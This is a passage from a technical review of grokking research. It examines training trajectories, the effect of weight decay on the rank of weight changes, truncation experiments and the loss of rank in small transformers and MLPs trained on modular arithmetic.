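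Almost any small subspace would give this figure. A vector's projection onto a random 24-dimensional subspace of a 290,000-dimensional space is about 0.9% as long as the vector, so by Pythagoras' theorem the part outside the subspace is 99.996% as long.

It is more informative to compare the trajectory subspace with a random subspace of the same dimension. The part of the commutators inside the trajectory subspace was 1.8–2.9 times as long as the part inside the random one. The commutators are therefore less orthogonal to the trajectory than expected by chance, although Xu cites this ratio in support of orthogonality. Some of the excess could arise because the trajectory directions lie only in the attention matrices, while the random ones cover the whole network. But even if the commutators lay entirely in the attention matrices, this could produce a ratio of at most about 1.5, so some of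 the alignment is real. In the earlier attention-only networks, Xu found a median ratio of 9.7 early in training and 2.1 late in training.

In any case, orthogonality would not show that the path stays in the subspace. The vector θ_AB − θ_BA is a displacement of the parameters, so if it points out of the subspace, swapping two batches moves the network at least slightly off the subspace.

### Pushing the network along the commutator

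Xu also tried to speed up grokking by pushing the weights along the commutator direction. The pushes began at step 500 and came every 50 steps, each 50 to 500 times as long as a gradient step. Control runs received equally long pushes in random directions. All 27 runs grokked at around step 3,200, no sooner than without the pushes. Xu concludes that a growing defect is not sufficient to cause grokking. But a push along the commutator doesn't necessarily make later steps more dependent on their order, so the experiment leaves open what a larger defect would do.

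Disturbances did seem to help on the other two tasks. After a single push, the bracket network began to grok at about step 1,500 instead of 2,900. The command network grokked at about step 8,500 when Xu repeatedly added noise orthogonal to the gradient, but a single large push kept it from grokking within its allotted steps. Xu reports the noise result as a 32% speed-up over the fastest normal run, but that run took 9,500 steps, so the speed-up is only 11%.

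Random variation could explain much of this. In the learning-rate experiments on brackets, three ordinary runs that differed only in their seed grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Several seeds would be needed to show reliably that an intervention has an effect of this size.

### The dispute over training in tiny subspaces

Researchers had already disagreed about the role of small subspaces in ordinary training. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, 2018) found that the gradient soon lies mostly in the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, and there were as many of them as classes in the dataset. Gur-Ari argued that following only this part of the gradient should lower the loss about as well as following all of it, and suggested that learning may happen in this subspace.

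Later experiments contradicted this. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), the loss stopped falling when training switched to the steep directions alone, but fell as usual when training switched to all the other directions. *BSFA* (2025) reports the same contrast. *DOME* (2025), which identifies the dominant directions from the variation between gradients on individual examples, found that removing them slightly improved accuracy. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extends the contrast to training in which several machines update their own copies of a network and periodically average them. The steep directions still affect stability, since networks trained without them from the start often diverged at high learning rates in the first paper.

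A two-parameter example shows how most of the gradient can contribute nothing to lowering the loss. Suppose the loss is 50x² + 0.5y² and training starts at x = 0.1, y = 1. The gradient there is (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length lies along x. With a step size of 0.02, x alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, while y shrinks by 2% per step. Training only y therefore lowers the loss from 1 towards 0.5, exactly as training both parameters does, while training only x leaves it at 1.

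Trajectory components differ from these steep directions because back-and-forth movement largely cancels out in the displacement. In the example, the leading component of a long path would lie mostly along y, the direction that lowers the loss. So training that fails in the steepest directions may still work in the trajectory's directions.

### Random subspaces and intrinsic dimension

Confining a network strictly requires changing what the optimiser can adjust. The experimenter chooses k directions, makes them the columns of a matrix P, and writes the parameters as

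θ = θ₀ + Pz

The optimiser then adjusts only the k numbers in z, so the weights stay in the subspace even with AdamW. When the directions are random, the problem's intrinsic dimension is the smallest k at which training reaches a chosen level of performance.

Intrinsic dimension depends on how large the set of solutions is. Suppose a network has three parameters and its solutions fill a plane. A random line through the starting point will almost always cross that plane, so one dimension is enough. If the solutions form a line, the network needs a random plane, and if there is a single solution, it needs all three dimensions. In each case, unrestricted training could still follow a straight path, which has one trajectory component. A trajectory can therefore have few components even when the intrinsic dimension is high. For example, a network that cannot learn in 16 random directions may still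 follow a nearly straight path when training is unrestricted.

Gressmann, Eaton-Rosen and Luschi (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases*, found that networks learned considerably better when the random directions changed at every step than when they stayed fixed. Changing the directions relaxes the constraint, because the training path can spread into many more dimensions than any one step allows.

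The choice of directions also matters. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024), which builds on restricted-training experiments by Li and colleagues (2018) and Song and colleagues (2024), sorts directions by how training affects a small change in the initial weights. Training was effective when confined to about 300 directions along which it shrinks the change, or about 1,000 along which it enlarges the change. The network needed about 4,000 directions when training left the change along them almost the same.

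### Describing a path and constraining it

A subspace that describes a training path well can still be a poor constraint on training, because its components summarise the path of one unrestricted network. A restricted network soon reaches different parameters, where the gradient is different and the subspace may lack the necessary directions.

For some grokking networks, the subspace contains a working solution, since a few whole-network components were enough to rebuild Xu's multi-task models. Training only the coefficients of those components, starting from the original initialisation, would show whether an optimiser can find that solution without leaving the subspace, although the subspace would still come from a run that had already grokked. The projection experiment doesn't answer this question because it used only attention directions and didn't confine the weights to them.

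## Does a low-dimensional trajectory leave individual weight matrices full-rank?

In Xu's networks, the change in each weight matrix over training is close to full-rank. Xu concludes that the algorithms these networks learn depend on nearly every direction of every matrix. But weight decay has erased each matrix's random initial weights by the end of training, and the change includes their removal. A random matrix has full rank whatever the network learns, so a full-rank change is weak evidence about the rank of the learned solution.

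### The case for holographic encoding

Xu calls the idea holographic encoding, after holograms, in which every part of the plate records the whole image. On this account, a learned algorithm consists of coordinated changes across all of a network's matrices, and simplifying any one matrix destroys the algorithm.

The evidence comes from the three-task models, in three sizes and at five strengths of weight decay. Xu simplified the weight changes of each trained network in several ways and measured how well the rebuilt network performed. The per-matrix method truncates the weight change ΔW of every matrix in the transformer's body to the same rank k and adds the result to the initial matrix:

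W_rebuilt = W(0) + [ΔW]ₖ

where [ΔW]ₖ is the truncated change. The joint method flattens each matrix's change into a row, stacks the rows into one large matrix and truncates that. The trajectory method keeps the first few trajectory components, as described earlier. All three leave the number embeddings and the output layers at their trained values.

The table shows mean accuracy over the three tasks at the weakest and strongest weight decay.

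| Parameters | Weight decay | Per-matrix, rank 64 | Joint, half rank | Five trajectory components | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315,427 | 0.1 | 67.3% | 0.9% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| 315,427 | 1.0 | 3.5% | 0.9% | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| 580,387 | 0.1 | 86.9% | 2.0% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| 580,387 | 1.0 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| 2,209,059 | 0.1 | 74.2% | 2.7% | 97.3% | 99.1% |
| 2,209,059 | 1.0 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 99.4% | 98.9% |

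Five trajectory components recover most of the accuracy in every case. When each matrix is truncated separately to rank 64, accuracy ranges from 3% to 87%, and Xu reports that recovery generally takes 80 to 100 directions or more. The joint method works only at full rank, where it loses nothing by construction.

The singular values of ΔW are also widely spread. On average, capturing 90% of a matrix's energy (its squared norm) requires about half of its directions, and capturing 99% requires 77–80%. At rank 50, the truncated changes keep about 88% of the energy, but accuracy is still near chance. Xu infers that the tasks need information in the remaining 12%, among the weak directions.

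By contrast, every network kept more than 99% accuracy when Xu truncated only the changes in the output layers' weights to rank 64 and left the shared body as trained. Xu therefore concludes that the holographic encoding is in the body.

These results vary more than Xu's summary suggests. The paper's introduction gives an accuracy of about 1% at rank 64, but seven of the 15 networks in its results keep more than 60%. Only three fall below 10%, all at a weight decay of 1.0. The largest model still answers 74% of the questions at the weakest decay, even though its matrices have up to 256 directions and rank 64 keeps as little as a quarter of them. The 1% figure does match Xu's two-task model in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, which scored 0.8–1.1% at rank 64 and over 99% at rank 128.

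So the networks do not all resist truncation equally, and weight decay accounts for much of the difference.

### What the weight change contains

Xu posted the holographic-encoding paper in February 2026, and no one appears to have published an objection or reply. The analysis below is an original calculation from the settings and results Xu reports.

At each training step, AdamW multiplies the parameters by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, and adds an update based on the gradients. After t steps the parameters are

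θ(t) = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ θ(0) + L(t)

The learned part, L(t), is the sum of all the gradient-based updates, each shrunk by the decay that came after it. Subtracting θ(0) from both sides gives the displacement:

θ(t) − θ(0) = −(1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ) θ(0) + L(t)

After t steps, a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of the initial weights remains. Xu used a learning rate η of 0.001. The smallest model, at a weight decay λ of 0.1, took about 157,000 steps to grok, leaving 0.9999¹⁵⁷⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.5 parts in ten million. The largest model, at a weight decay of 1.0, took 6,400 steps, leaving 0.999⁶⁴⁰⁰, or 0.17%. In both networks, the displacement is therefore almost exactly L(t) − θ(0), the learned part minus the entire random initialisation.

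The initial weights can still influence the final ones, since they affect the updates during training. The learned part may even contain some of θ(0), if the gradient counteracted weight decay in certain directions, but nothing else preserves the initial weights.

Decay of the initial weights, as in the earlier example, moves the network along a straight line but makes a full-rank change to each matrix, so this decay alone produces both of the results that Xu contrasts.

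Suppose that a 128 × 128 matrix learns something very simple, so that its learned part is always a multiple of one fixed matrix R of rank one. The path of this matrix is

ΔW(t) = −c(t) W(0) + a(t) R

where c(t) rises from 0 to 1 as the initial weights decay and a(t) grows as the network learns. The path has only two dimensions, so two uncentred trajectory components rebuild the final matrix exactly. The total change is about aR − W(0), which has rank 127 or 128, so rebuilding the matrix from its singular directions takes nearly all of them. Yet the final matrix is aR, with a rank of one.

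This example shows why the comparison in Xu's table favours trajectory components. A single component can remove the initial weights from every matrix at once, whereas per-matrix truncation has to remove them direction by direction and discards everything outside the directions it keeps.

The same term may help explain why the first component is so large in Xu's whole-network analyses. A weight decay of 1.0 shrinks the contribution of the initial weights to 1% of its original size by about step 4,600. In a run of 25,000 steps with evenly spaced checkpoints, more than 80% of the checkpoints therefore contain nearly the same −θ(0), which adds to the uncentred first component. Measuring the angle between that component and θ(0) would show how much of it comes from the loss of the initial weights. Decay cannot be the only reason for straight paths, since networks trained without decay also had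 them.

### Comparing the weight changes with noise

If the initial weights dominate ΔW, its energy ranks should be close to those of a random matrix, which can be derived from standard results.

Take a large square matrix with independent random entries, scaled so that its largest singular value is about 2. Its singular values follow the quarter-circle law: their density at s is √(4 − s²)/π, for s between 0 and 2. Suppose we keep only the singular values above 2 sin a. The share of directions kept is

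1 − (2a + sin 2a)/π

and they hold this share of the energy:

1 − (2a − ½ sin 4a)/π

Setting the energy share to 90% gives a ≈ 0.407 and a 51% share of directions. Setting it to 99% gives a ≈ 0.182 and a 77% share of directions. For large matrices, these figures don't depend on matrix size.

A random matrix that is twice as wide as it is tall has fewer very small singular values than a square one, so it takes more of its directions to capture the same share of the energy, about 66% of them for 90% and 93% for 99%. The feed-forward matrices in Xu's models have this shape. Xu counts 12 matrices in the body of the two-layer model, which is consistent with four square attention matrices and two feed-forward matrices per layer. The table's figures for pure noise are averages over such a layer.

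| Matrices | Directions for 90% of energy | Directions for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Random, square | 51% | 77% |
| Random, 2:1 | 66% | 93% |
| Random, average over one layer | 56% | 82% |
| The same, plus a learned part of rank 10 | 51% | 80% |
| Xu's two smaller models | 50–52% | about 80% |
| Xu's largest model | 44–50% | 77–80% |

Xu's measurements are slightly below the values for pure noise, so the weight changes are a little more concentrated than random matrices. A low-rank learned part would have this effect. The fourth row gives a rough estimate for 128-direction matrices in which a rank-10 learned part makes up 30% of the squared length of ΔW and the initial noise makes up the rest. The estimated energy ranks are 51% and 80%, about the same as in Xu's two smaller models.

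This agreement shows that an energy rank of half the directions is compatible with a learned part that uses fewer than a tenth of them. It doesn't show that the learned part has rank 10, because other combinations of rank and size would fit as well. The broad spread of singular values could come almost entirely from the initialisation, though Xu takes it as a property of the solution.

The subtraction can also have the opposite effect. In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023), Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues trained image and language transformers and found that the difference between the trained and initial weights had low rank, which grew gradually during training. They note that this is consistent with an earlier report that trained transformer weights are not low-rank, since the initial weights might not be low-rank either. Subtracting the initial weights removes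 noise and leaves what the network learned if those weights survive training, but adds noise if weight decay has erased them.

LoRA, a fine-tuning method, adds a trainable low-rank matrix to each existing weight matrix, which assumes that the useful change has low rank. Xu also suggests that this assumption may fail for networks that have grokked, because their weight changes during training were full-rank. But LoRA keeps the existing weights in place, so its low-rank matrices do not have to cancel a random initialisation.

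### What truncation puts back into the network

Truncating ΔW does more than remove part of what the network learned. It also restores part of the random initial matrix.

Suppose a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix starts training with diagonal entries 1 and 1 and ends with 3 and 0. The trained matrix has rank one. The change has diagonal entries 2 and −1, and truncating it to rank one keeps only the 2. Adding this truncated change to the initial matrix gives diagonal entries 3 and 1, so the second entry, which training had reduced to zero, is back at 1. Truncating the trained matrix to rank one would have left it unchanged.

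In a large network, the dropped part of ΔW is mostly initial noise if the learned part has low rank and is strong enough to occupy the leading directions. The quarter-circle law then gives the approximate amount of noise that comes back. For a 128 × 128 random matrix, the part left out by truncation has this length, relative to the whole matrix:

| Rank kept | Length of the part left out |
|---|---|
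| 50 | 44% |
| 64 | 33% |
| 80 | 21% |
| 100 | 9% |

At rank 64, every square matrix in the body therefore regains random weights about a third as long as its initial matrix, and the 2:1 feed-forward matrices regain nearly half, so the errors enter every layer at once. Xu's networks recover at around 80 to 100 directions, where the random weights in a square matrix fall from about a fifth of the initial length to less than a tenth. Xu interprets the recovery as the return of weak but essential directions of the solution. The networks could equally be recovering because little enough noise remains for the solution to work.

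The success with the output layers is weaker evidence than it looks. Each output layer maps 128 or 256 numbers to 97 possible answers, so its rank is at most 97, and truncating it to rank 64 keeps two-thirds of its directions. That leaves less noise than in the body of the small models, and no later layer can amplify it. Truncating a single matrix in the body to two-thirds of its rank, with the others left intact, would be a closer comparison.

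Xu's other compression tests in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* have the same problem. One is the rescaling test mentioned earlier, which multiplies the displacement by a factor s:

θ(0) + s(θ_final − θ(0)) = s θ_final + (1 − s) θ(0)

Setting s = 0.95 shrinks the trained weights by 5% and adds 5% of the initial weights, while s = 1.05 enlarges the trained weights by 5% and subtracts 5% of the initial weights. The network fails in both cases, which Xu takes to mean that the solution occupies an extremely precise point in parameter space. But if weight decay has made the trained weights much smaller than the initial ones, 5% of the initial weights may be a large change relative to the trained weights. Multiplying the trained weights by 0.95 would test sensitivity to scale without adding any of the initial weights.

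Xu also pruned the displacement by setting its smallest entries to zero, which returns the corresponding weights to their random initial values rather than to zero as in ordinary pruning. Keeping the largest half of the entries preserved 99.3% of the squared length but left accuracy at chance, and partial recovery began only when 80% of the entries were kept.

### Why stronger weight decay looks less compressible

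At rank 64, accuracy in the smallest model falls from 67% at a weight decay of 0.1 to 3.5% at 1.0. Accuracy in the other two models is also far lower at 1.0, although in the largest it barely changes until the decay exceeds 0.3. According to Xu, stronger decay forces the network to use every available dimension of each matrix and pushes the essential information into the weak directions.

Restored noise would produce the same trend. A network tolerates less noise when its trained weights are smaller, and stronger decay generally makes them smaller. But the noise comes from the initial matrix, which is the same size at every strength of decay. In the 2 × 2 example, truncation left a stray weight of 1 beside a useful weight of 3. If stronger decay had reduced the useful weight to 2.1, the change would have been 1.1 in the first channel and −1 in the second. Truncating the change to rank one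 would still leave a stray weight of 1, now nearly half the size of the useful one. The solution would have the same rank in both cases, but the rebuilt network would be further from working.

Larger trained weights could also increase the weakly decayed networks' margins, making these networks look more compressible even if their solutions used just as many directions.

Xu's energy ranks partly support the noise explanation. If the learned part is low-rank and is larger under weak decay, it should make up more of ΔW and lower the energy rank. This happens in the largest model, where the share of directions needed for 90% of the energy is 44% at a weight decay of 0.1 and 50% at 1.0. In the two smaller models, the share stays at 50–52%, although their accuracy at rank 64 changes just as much.

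Xu also reports that the entropy of the singular values stays at about 0.87 at every strength of decay, and describes the result as the same energy with a different function. Initial noise could explain much of this constancy, since all the networks start with the same kind of random matrices. But it doesn't explain why the learned part, which presumably changes in size, has so little visible effect in the smaller models. Comparing the norms of the initial and final matrices at each strength of decay would show whether the noise is large enough to account for the constancy.

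*Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) also gives a reason to examine the scale of the initial weights. It identifies a regime of training on modular addition in which changing that scale produces a linear trade-off between training loss and how far the model can be compressed. Repeating Xu's truncations with smaller initial weights would test the effect of the noise directly, although a different initial scale could also change the solution the network learns.

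### What the joint decomposition tests

Per-matrix truncation treats each matrix separately, so it could miss a simple pattern that several matrices share. Xu designed the joint decomposition to find such patterns. It uses one row for each matrix in the model's body, which gives 12 rows for the smallest model and 24 for the other two. Xu pads the shorter rows with zeros so that all rows have the same length.

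Stacking reveals a shared pattern only when the flattened rows are similar entry by entry. Rows from independent random matrices are almost perpendicular, since two random rows of 16,384 numbers have a typical cosine of 1/√16,384, or about 0.008. If the initial matrices are independent and their noise makes up most of ΔW, the stacked rows will also be nearly perpendicular.

If the rows are exactly perpendicular and differ in length, the singular directions of the stacked matrix point along the rows. Truncating 12 rows to rank six then keeps the six longest weight changes in full and sets the other six to zero, which returns those six matrices to their random initial values. If the rows have similar lengths, small overlaps between them determine the singular directions, so truncation may damage all 12 changes. Either way, truncation removes about half of the information about how the matrices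 changed, so near-chance accuracy is unsurprising.

This also explains the sudden recovery that Xu describes. In the largest model at a weight decay of 0.1, accuracy is 48% at rank 20 and 99% at the full rank of 24. With perpendicular rows, rank 20 would correspond to resetting the four matrices that changed least. Resetting those four directly and measuring the accuracy would show whether the decomposition does anything more than reset matrices.

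Matrices can also work together perfectly without resembling one another. Suppose that matrix A copies the second input number into the first position, and that matrix B then copies the first number back into the second:

A = [0 1; 0 0], B = [0 0; 1 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Applying A and then B preserves the second number, and removing either matrix destroys the computation. The coordination is complete, because B reads from exactly the position that A writes to. But the flattened rows are (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), which are perpendicular, so the joint decomposition finds nothing in common between them.

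It may therefore still be possible to learn how the matrices work together without the training trajectory, even though the joint method failed. A better static test would compare the output directions of each trained matrix with the input directions of the next matrix the network applies.

### Truncating the final weights

Truncating the trained matrices themselves, rather than their changes, would directly test whether they are full-rank. The experiment would be the same as Xu's, except that the rebuilt matrix would be [W_final]ₖ instead of W(0) + [ΔW]ₖ. If the networks worked at ranks well below 64, that would refute the claim that their algorithms need nearly all the directions of each matrix. If they still needed 80 to 100 directions, the claim would hold and the objection about initial noise would no longer apply.

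The test requires no further training, because Xu's method already uses the initial and final weights. A control could use the same weights. For each k, the experimenter would truncate W(0) to rank k and add the discarded remainder to the trained matrix. This leaves the learned weights intact and adds roughly as much noise as truncating ΔW would. If accuracy then fell about as far as in Xu's experiment, the noise would be enough to explain the failure.

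Some evidence suggests that trained matrices have a lower rank than their changes. Mehendale and Chopra truncated the final weights of their one-layer transformer, one matrix at a time, and found that about 8–13 directions were enough. *Grokking, Rank Minimization and Generalization in Deep Learning* also reports that generalisation coincides with a low-rank solution in the weights themselves. These results may not apply to Xu's networks, which have more layers and learn three tasks at once.

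Xu's own analysis of trained attention matrices in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* supports the same conclusion. Xu tracked the singular values of the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each position in the input attends to the others. Early in training, the two largest singular values of the query matrix were nearly equal. In all six multi-task grokking runs that Xu examined, a gap opened between them, and one direction came to dominate. The gap stayed small in runs without weight decay. In the single-task networks, one direction also became dominant as the network generalised.

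Xu calls these attention matrices "rank-1-dominated", which seems to conflict with the same paper's claim that modular arithmetic uses the full capacity of every weight matrix. Both can be true if the network still needs the weaker directions, which a dominant singular value doesn't rule out. But the first description is based on the trained weights, while the claim about full capacity is based on tests of the weights' change from their random initialization.

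## When do weight matrices lose rank during grokking?

In one-layer transformers, most weight matrices lose rank while test accuracy is rising. The number of directions per matrix that affect the network's outputs falls from several dozen to about ten. A simpler network can grok the same task and still use nearly every direction of its first layer, so this loss of rank does not occur in all cases of grokking.

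### Rank and validation loss fall together

*Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tracks the singular values of every weight matrix in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. When trained on 30% of the pairs with a weight decay of 1.0, the network grokked, and all its matrices lost rank as the held-out loss dropped. With the same data and no weight decay, the network did not generalise and its matrices did not lose rank within the training budget.

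More data partly made up for the lack of weight decay. Without decay, a network trained on 90% of the pairs generalised and its matrices had low rank from early in training. Another trained on 70% generalised gradually and showed a similar trend. In these runs, low rank was more consistently associated with generalisation than with weight decay.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) describes a 12-layer network without attention that learned to classify handwritten digits. Its weight matrices also lost rank as its validation error fell. Yunis writes that neither grokking nor low-rank weights occur without sufficient weight decay. The claim about rank is too strong, since the same chapter reports that rank fell with 90% of the data and no weight decay.

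The plots in both works understate how far rank fell. Their "effective rank" is the entropy H of the singular values divided by the matrix's full rank, whereas effective rank as defined earlier is e^H. If a matrix goes from 128 equal nonzero singular values to 10, e^H falls by 92%, but H falls by only 53%, from 4.85 to 2.30.

Weight decay also complicates the comparison between the runs. Shrinking a whole matrix uniformly leaves its effective rank unchanged, because the singular values keep their proportions. But if training maintains a few learned directions while the random initial weights decay around them, the effective rank falls. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, the effective rank of one feed-forward matrix fell to about 60% of its starting value as the initial weights decayed, whether or not the network grokked. The grokking run of Yunis and colleagues had the same weight decay,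 which probably caused part of its fall in rank too. Isolating the part due to grokking requires a comparison with networks that have the same decay but have not generalised.

### How many directions the transformer uses

Mehendale and Chopra made that comparison. They analysed four matrices in detail: the embedding, which turns each number into a vector; the input and output matrices of the feed-forward layer; and the unembedding, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible answer. For the 29 runs that grokked, they measured the output rank every 250 steps and aligned the runs by onset.

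Three thousand steps before onset, when test accuracy averaged 16%, the output rank was between 27 and 53, depending on the matrix. It had fallen to 11–17 by onset and to 9–14 after another 3,000 steps. The table compares these networks with the seven that memorised their training data but did not generalise within 25,000 steps.

| Networks | Embedding | Feed-forward input | Feed-forward output | Unembedding | Test accuracy |
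|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokked, 500 steps before onset | 19.9 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 82% |
| Grokked, 3,000 steps after onset | 8.6 | 13.8 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 100% |
| Not grokked, decay 1.0 (one run) | 23 | 26 | 49 | 55 | 8% |
| Not grokked, decay 0.3 (three runs) | 29–30 | 30–31 | 48–52 | 53–59 | 9–13% |
| Not grokked, decay 0.1 (three runs) | 35–38 | 35–37 | 67–69 | 78–83 | 2–4% |

At the end of training, the networks that had only memorised needed two to nine times as many directions as those that had grokked. However, six of these seven memorising networks had weaker weight decay, which by itself leaves more of the random initial weights in place. The seventh had the same decay as the grokking networks and ended with about as many directions as they had 3,000 steps before onset, so it may have needed more time.

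Comparing networks at the same training step avoids both problems, because they all have the same weight decay and the same amount of training. At step 10,000, 12 of the 29 seeds had passed the onset of grokking and 17 had not. Capturing 99% of the energy in the feed-forward input matrix took an average of 43 directions in the networks that had grokked and 77 in those that had not. By step 15,000, the averages were 22 and 67. Neither weight decay nor training time can explain this difference, so the loss of rank is tied to the transition itself.

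When the matrices lose rank, they seem to be losing the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues devised two tests for this. The restricted loss is the training loss when only the waves at the key frequencies remain in the network's outputs, so it falls as the circular algorithm forms. The excluded loss is the training loss with those waves removed, so it rises as the network loses the memorised answers. In Mehendale and Chopra's networks, the restricted loss was halfway down about 2,000 steps before onset, and the excluded loss was halfway up about 1,000 steps before. The output ranks of the feed-forward and unembedding matrices were halfway down 740–960 steps before onset, close to the rise in excluded loss. The embedding lost rank later, around onset.

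The remaining directions contain the solution. The network kept 99.8% test accuracy when the feed-forward input matrix was truncated to its leading 13 or so directions. Projecting that matrix onto the same number of random directions reduced test accuracy to 12%, and the results were worse for the other three matrices.

### Growing margins can look like a loss of rank

Mehendale and Chopra's simpler network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one layer of 128 hidden units that square their inputs. It is trained with squared-error loss on targets of 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer. After the network groks, the first layer's accuracy rank falls from 110 at step 12,500, around onset, to 65 at step 20,000, but the output rank doesn't fall.

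| Step | Median margin | Accuracy rank | Output rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 0.025 | 119 | 122 |
| 20,000 | 0.470 | 65 | 122 |
| 100,000 | 0.611 | 89 | 127 |

For example, a network choosing among three answers might score them 0.5, 0.4 and 0 early in training, where the first is correct. Truncating a matrix lowers the first score by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, so the network gives the wrong answer. Later, the scores are 1.0, 0.2 and 0, and truncation shifts the first two by 0.16 in the same directions, but the correct answer still wins by 0.84 to 0.36. In both cases the error is 22% as long as the original score vector, so both truncations fail the 10% test for output rank, but only the later one passes the accuracy test.

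The MLP's margin grew more than fourfold between steps 12,500 and 20,000, so its answers could stay the same despite much larger errors. The truncated network still approximated the original poorly. An untrained MLP already has an output rank of 116, and one trained on random labels has 123, so grokking did not reduce the number of directions on which the outputs depended.

The accuracy rank later rises again, from 65 to 89, although the network continues to answer every question correctly. The squaring in the hidden units explains this. Write t for the part of a unit's input that comes from the 65 leading directions and r for the rest. Dropping r changes the unit's output by

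(t + r)² − t² = 2tr + r²

The leading directions kept growing after step 20,000, which made t larger, so dropping the same r changed the outputs more. By step 100,000, the change due to the 2tr term had nearly doubled, while the margin had grown by only 30%. Keeping the top 65 directions gave 99% test accuracy at step 20,000 but 58% at the end of training, so an accuracy rank means little without the training step.

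Under a stricter test, which requires each question's margin to stay within 10% of its original value, the count falls from 124 before onset to 113 at step 20,000, then rises to 121. This drop is small compared with the fall in accuracy rank.

### Counting directions from frequencies

The circular algorithm gives a rough prediction of how many directions each network should need. For one frequency, the embedding has to supply cos(wa) and sin(wa) for every number a. Let c be the list of the 97 cosines and s the list of the 97 sines. The embedding matrix for that frequency is then

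E = c pᵀ + s qᵀ

where p and q are the directions in the network's internal space that carry the cosine and the sine. This is a sum of two rank-one matrices, so each frequency takes up two directions.

In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, an average of 4.2 frequencies held 90% of the embedding's Fourier power, the summed squares of the strengths of its waves. At two directions per frequency, that gives an expected rank of about 8. The measured accuracy ranks were close to this for the embedding (7.7), the feed-forward output matrix (8.7) and the unembedding (8.8). The feed-forward input matrix needed 13, which is between the totals for two directions per frequency (8) and four (17), so the simple count doesn't explain it.

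The MLP has no shared embedding. Its input is a list of 194 entries, all zero except for a 1 marking the first number among the first 97 entries and a 1 marking the second number among the rest. At one frequency, each hidden unit computes

α cos(wa) + β sin(wa) + γ cos(wb) + δ sin(wb)

If the four coefficients vary independently from unit to unit, the frequency takes up four directions of the first layer. They do seem to vary. Mehendale and Chopra found that the phases of the waves in a and b were spread all around the circle, and that the differences between the two phases were close to uniformly distributed.

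At four directions per frequency, 32 frequencies are enough for the matrix to reach its maximum rank of 128. The MLP spreads 99% of its power over about 45 of the 48 available frequencies, which would require about 180 directions, more than the matrix can have. As expected, the layer stays close to full rank.

The count predicts the accuracy rank less well. For MLPs trained on multiplication, twice the number of frequencies holding 99% of the power was 90.0, almost the same as the final accuracy rank of 89.8. On addition modulo 113, the two numbers were 105.5 and 85.5, so the agreement on multiplication was probably a coincidence, especially as the derivation gives four directions per frequency for this layer, not two.

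The squared-error loss helps explain why the MLP's outputs depend on so many frequencies. A target with a single 1 among 97 entries contains every frequency in equal strength. Its 97 Fourier components are a constant and a cosine and sine for each of 48 frequencies. A network that matched its targets except for one missing frequency would have an error of √(2/97), or 14%, which exceeds the 10% allowed when measuring the output rank. Even with a tolerance of 30%, only four of the 48 frequencies could be missing.

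### A late loss of rank after grokking

Cross-entropy, the loss used for the transformers, requires only that the right answer score well above the others. Mehendale and Chopra therefore trained the MLP with cross-entropy too, to see whether the loss explained its high rank. The outputs came to depend on fewer directions, but only long after the network had grokked. The table shows the results at a learning rate of 0.01, averaged over five seeds for each weight decay.

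| Weight decay | Onset | Output rank just after onset | Output rank at step 100,000 | Effective rank at step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,100 | 120 | 70 | 71 |
| 0.03 | 4,500 | 120 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 2,300 | 120 | 118 | 116 |

In the last row, weight decay shrinks the MLP's weights by the same fraction per step as in the transformer. The MLP grokked sooner but ended with nearly full rank. Neither the loss nor the weight decay therefore reproduces the transformer's drop in rank in this MLP. Mehendale and Chopra attribute the difference to architecture. In the transformer, attention passes the feed-forward layer an input that already lies in a few directions, whereas the MLP takes in both numbers directly. This explanation is reasonable, but the two networks differ in several parts at once, and no experiment varies them separately.

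At a weight decay of 0.3 or more, the MLP's weights shrank almost to zero, its effective rank fell to 1, and its accuracy stayed at chance. A network can therefore have low rank without having generalised.

The table also goes against the usual association between weight decay and low rank, because stronger decay left the MLP with a higher rank. Effective rank can fall because training removes weak directions, or because it enlarges strong ones and leaves the weak ones unchanged. For example, a matrix with ten singular values of 1 has an effective rank of 10. If one of them grows to 10 and the others stay at 1, the effective rank drops to 5.7, even though no direction has been removed.

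The second process explains the late fall in the squared-error MLP's effective rank. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, its largest singular value roughly doubled, from 112 to 218, while the 63 weakest directions hardly changed in size. Weight decay opposes this growth. Without weight decay, effective rank fell by 15% from its peak after onset, but at a weight decay of 0.1 it fell by only 0.5%.

The growth depends on a tiny constant, here 10⁻⁸, that AdamW adds to the running average by which it divides each update, to prevent division by zero. Late in training, the gradients become smaller than this constant, so the constant sets the divisor. With a learning rate of 0.001, AdamW then behaves like ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001/10⁻⁸, or 100,000. When Mehendale and Chopra raised the constant to 10⁻⁶ from step 20,000 onwards, the effective rank ended at 118 instead of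 105.

They infer that the same process causes the cross-entropy MLP's late narrowing, because its output rank ends close to its effective rank at every weight decay. The inference is less secure for this loss, because they did not repeat the change of constant with it. Whatever the cause, the MLP narrows tens of thousands of steps after solving the task, whereas the transformer narrows while solving it.

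### What happens in the attention matrices

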